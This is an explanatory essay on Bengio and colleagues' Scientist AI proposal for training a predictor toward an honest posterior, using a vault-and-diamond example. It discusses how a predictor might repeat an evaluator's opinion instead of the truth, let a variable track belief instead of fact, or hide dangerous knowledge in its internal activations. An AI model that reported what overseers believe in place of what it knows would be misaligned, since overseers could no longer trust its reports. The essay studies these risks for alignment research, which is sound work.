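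The ideal predictor would do this for every statement at once. It would start from a prior P₀ that favours short causal explanations and update on the whole dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Bengio and colleagues call this posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the evidence. Training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it gives no direct incentive to please users.

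### The argument for accuracy

The training objective must be zero for the posterior and positive for every other set of answers. A predictor trained to the minimum therefore gives the posterior probability for every question, including those about latent variables. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough computing power, the predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask in practice. Unjustified confidence is then rare. For example, the predictor will seldom give a statement a probability above 95 per cent when the posterior probability is below 90 per cent.

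How useful it is for a predictor to be close to the posterior depends on the question. If the answer can be deduced from the data, the posterior is 0 or 1 and the predictor will approach the right answer. Many questions about latent variables, such as what someone intends, can never be answered with certainty. The predictor can still be right about the probability that the evidence supports, for instance that it is below 10 per cent. A reader could not reasonably demand more, but the accuracy of the answer then depends on the prior and on how informative the records are.

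Bengio and colleagues answer several objections to this argument. One is that the method must take sides on moral and other contested claims. They reply that it can record who made a claim without deciding whether the claim can be true or false at all. They do not promise that the method will converge on moral truth.

Another objection is that the data will contain almost no factual records outside mathematics and science, so the predictor may not learn what "X is true" means in other subjects. The reply is that the Explainer has to use "X is true" statements in every subject where people make claims, which gives the predictor practice with them. A further assumption is that factual causes will usually explain the data best, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a premise for experiments to test.

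A third objection is that nobody has unlimited data or can calculate such a posterior exactly. They accept this, and suggest using safety margins and refusing to answer when uncertainty is high.

### What ties a latent statement to the world?

The predictor trains on many statements that no measurement checks, but it never gets the correct answers for them. Suppose the evaluator calls the vault safe in 99 of 100 cases and reports tampering in the other. Tampering may occur in 1 per cent of cases, with the evaluator catching all of it, or in 20 per cent of cases, with her catching only one in twenty. Both explanations predict her statements equally well, but a vault she calls safe is certainly safe under the first and has about a 19 per cent chance of having been tampered with under the second.

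Her statements alone can't show which explanation is right, but evidence from elsewhere could help, such as how often robbers succeed at similar vaults or how often people miss the kind of tampering that inspectors later discover. Bengio and colleagues allow such evidence to count by requiring the predictor to reuse causal mechanisms it learned from past data. This is still generalization from checkable cases to uncheckable ones, but the assumption about reliability is now an explicit part of the model, and the predictor can be uncertain about it. Where no other evidence bears on the question, the choice between explanations depends on the prior.

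Another problem is that a variable labelled "the diamond is safe" might come to represent whether informed people would accept that claim, rather than whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues expect many kinds of evidence to prevent this, because the variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, logical consequences, contradictions, measurements and statements by many sources. A variable with a hidden alternative meaning would need a longer description and would usually not fit all of this evidence.

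Measurements are the strongest evidence in this answer, because scientific instruments sometimes contradict what informed people believed, and a variable that tracks opinion would predict those readings badly. Most of the other evidence is weaker, because a variable for informed opinion would pass the same tests. Informed people who accept a claim in English also accept it in French, and they usually accept its obvious consequences. Such a variable might even explain people's statements better than a variable for truth would, since people say what they believe whether or not it is true. The argument from description length is as uncertain here as in the earlier comparisons of honest reporters with simulators.

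Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to express uncertainty where a statement's meaning is poorly anchored. Uncertainty would be a good response to an unresolvable question, and better than confidently repeating the evaluator's opinion. But this is an assumption about how the trained predictor will behave, and the predictor could be uncertain about the alternative meaning only if it recognised that meaning.

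### Do the impossibility results apply?

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, and give a 2025 version of Scientist AI as an example. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and the July 2026 one.

The newer paper suggests a reply. Friedl and colleagues' result on training with correct labels applies to a strategy that does not distinguish between reporters with equally good training records. An objective that only the posterior can minimise does distinguish between them. In the second explanation of the vault, once the evaluator has called the diamond safe, the posterior probability that it is safe is about 0.81. The probability that she will call it safe is 0.99 before she speaks and 1 afterwards. Because these probabilities differ, a predictor that gives her verdict when asked about the diamond has a positive loss, even if nobody ever learns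 where the diamond is.

The reply works logically because it assumes an objective that favours the honest answer on unresolvable questions, which takes the proposal outside the theorem. These questions have no observed answers, so that preference has to come from the prior and from the requirement that the predictor's probabilities be consistent. As with the earlier penalties, consistency alone is not enough. The developers must also supply a prior under which statements about diamonds are about diamonds, and the training procedure must follow that prior faithfully. The objective has a unique minimum, but that minimum may not have the meaning the developers intended.

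The guarantee also weakens when training doesn't reach the minimum loss. Suppose the loss is the average squared distance from the posterior, and a predictor gives the evaluator's opinion instead of the truth on one question in 10,000. If the two probabilities differ by 0.18, this adds only about three millionths to the loss. Training may never remove an error that small. Bengio and colleagues require training to give significant weight to questions about specified harms, which would make errors on those questions add more to the loss. Developers could do the same for other important unresolvable questions if they knew which ones to include.

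Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution because their design reaches only the knowledge that the predictor can put into words. Auditors can inspect the causes that the Explainer proposes, but a network might also hold knowledge in its internal activations that never appears in any statement. In a separate safety argument, the researchers try to show that training would be very unlikely to produce a predictor that hides dangerous knowledge in this way. That argument doesn't require every such belief to be accessible.

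### What nobody has built

The July 2026 paper contains no experiments. It states requirements for the sorting program and the training objective, but gives no algorithm for the program and no practical way to calculate the objective for a large model. A full version would need a huge dataset of sorted records and a predictor trained on them from scratch, because a language model already trained to continue ordinary text might retain human habits of speech. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model as a preliminary test.

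They also propose comparing the predictor's answers to "X is true" and "A said X", and checking whether the answers stay the same when the statements are paraphrased or translated. A predictor that tracks informed opinion could pass both tests. A more demanding experiment would use a subject on which most people, including experts, were wrong until somebody took a measurement. The developers would remove that measurement and everything written after it from the training data, keep the earlier statements and any indirect evidence, and ask the predictor what is true. If the indirect evidence counts against the experts' view, an honest predictor should be less confident in that view than they were, and should be able to predict accurately that they would disagree with its answer.
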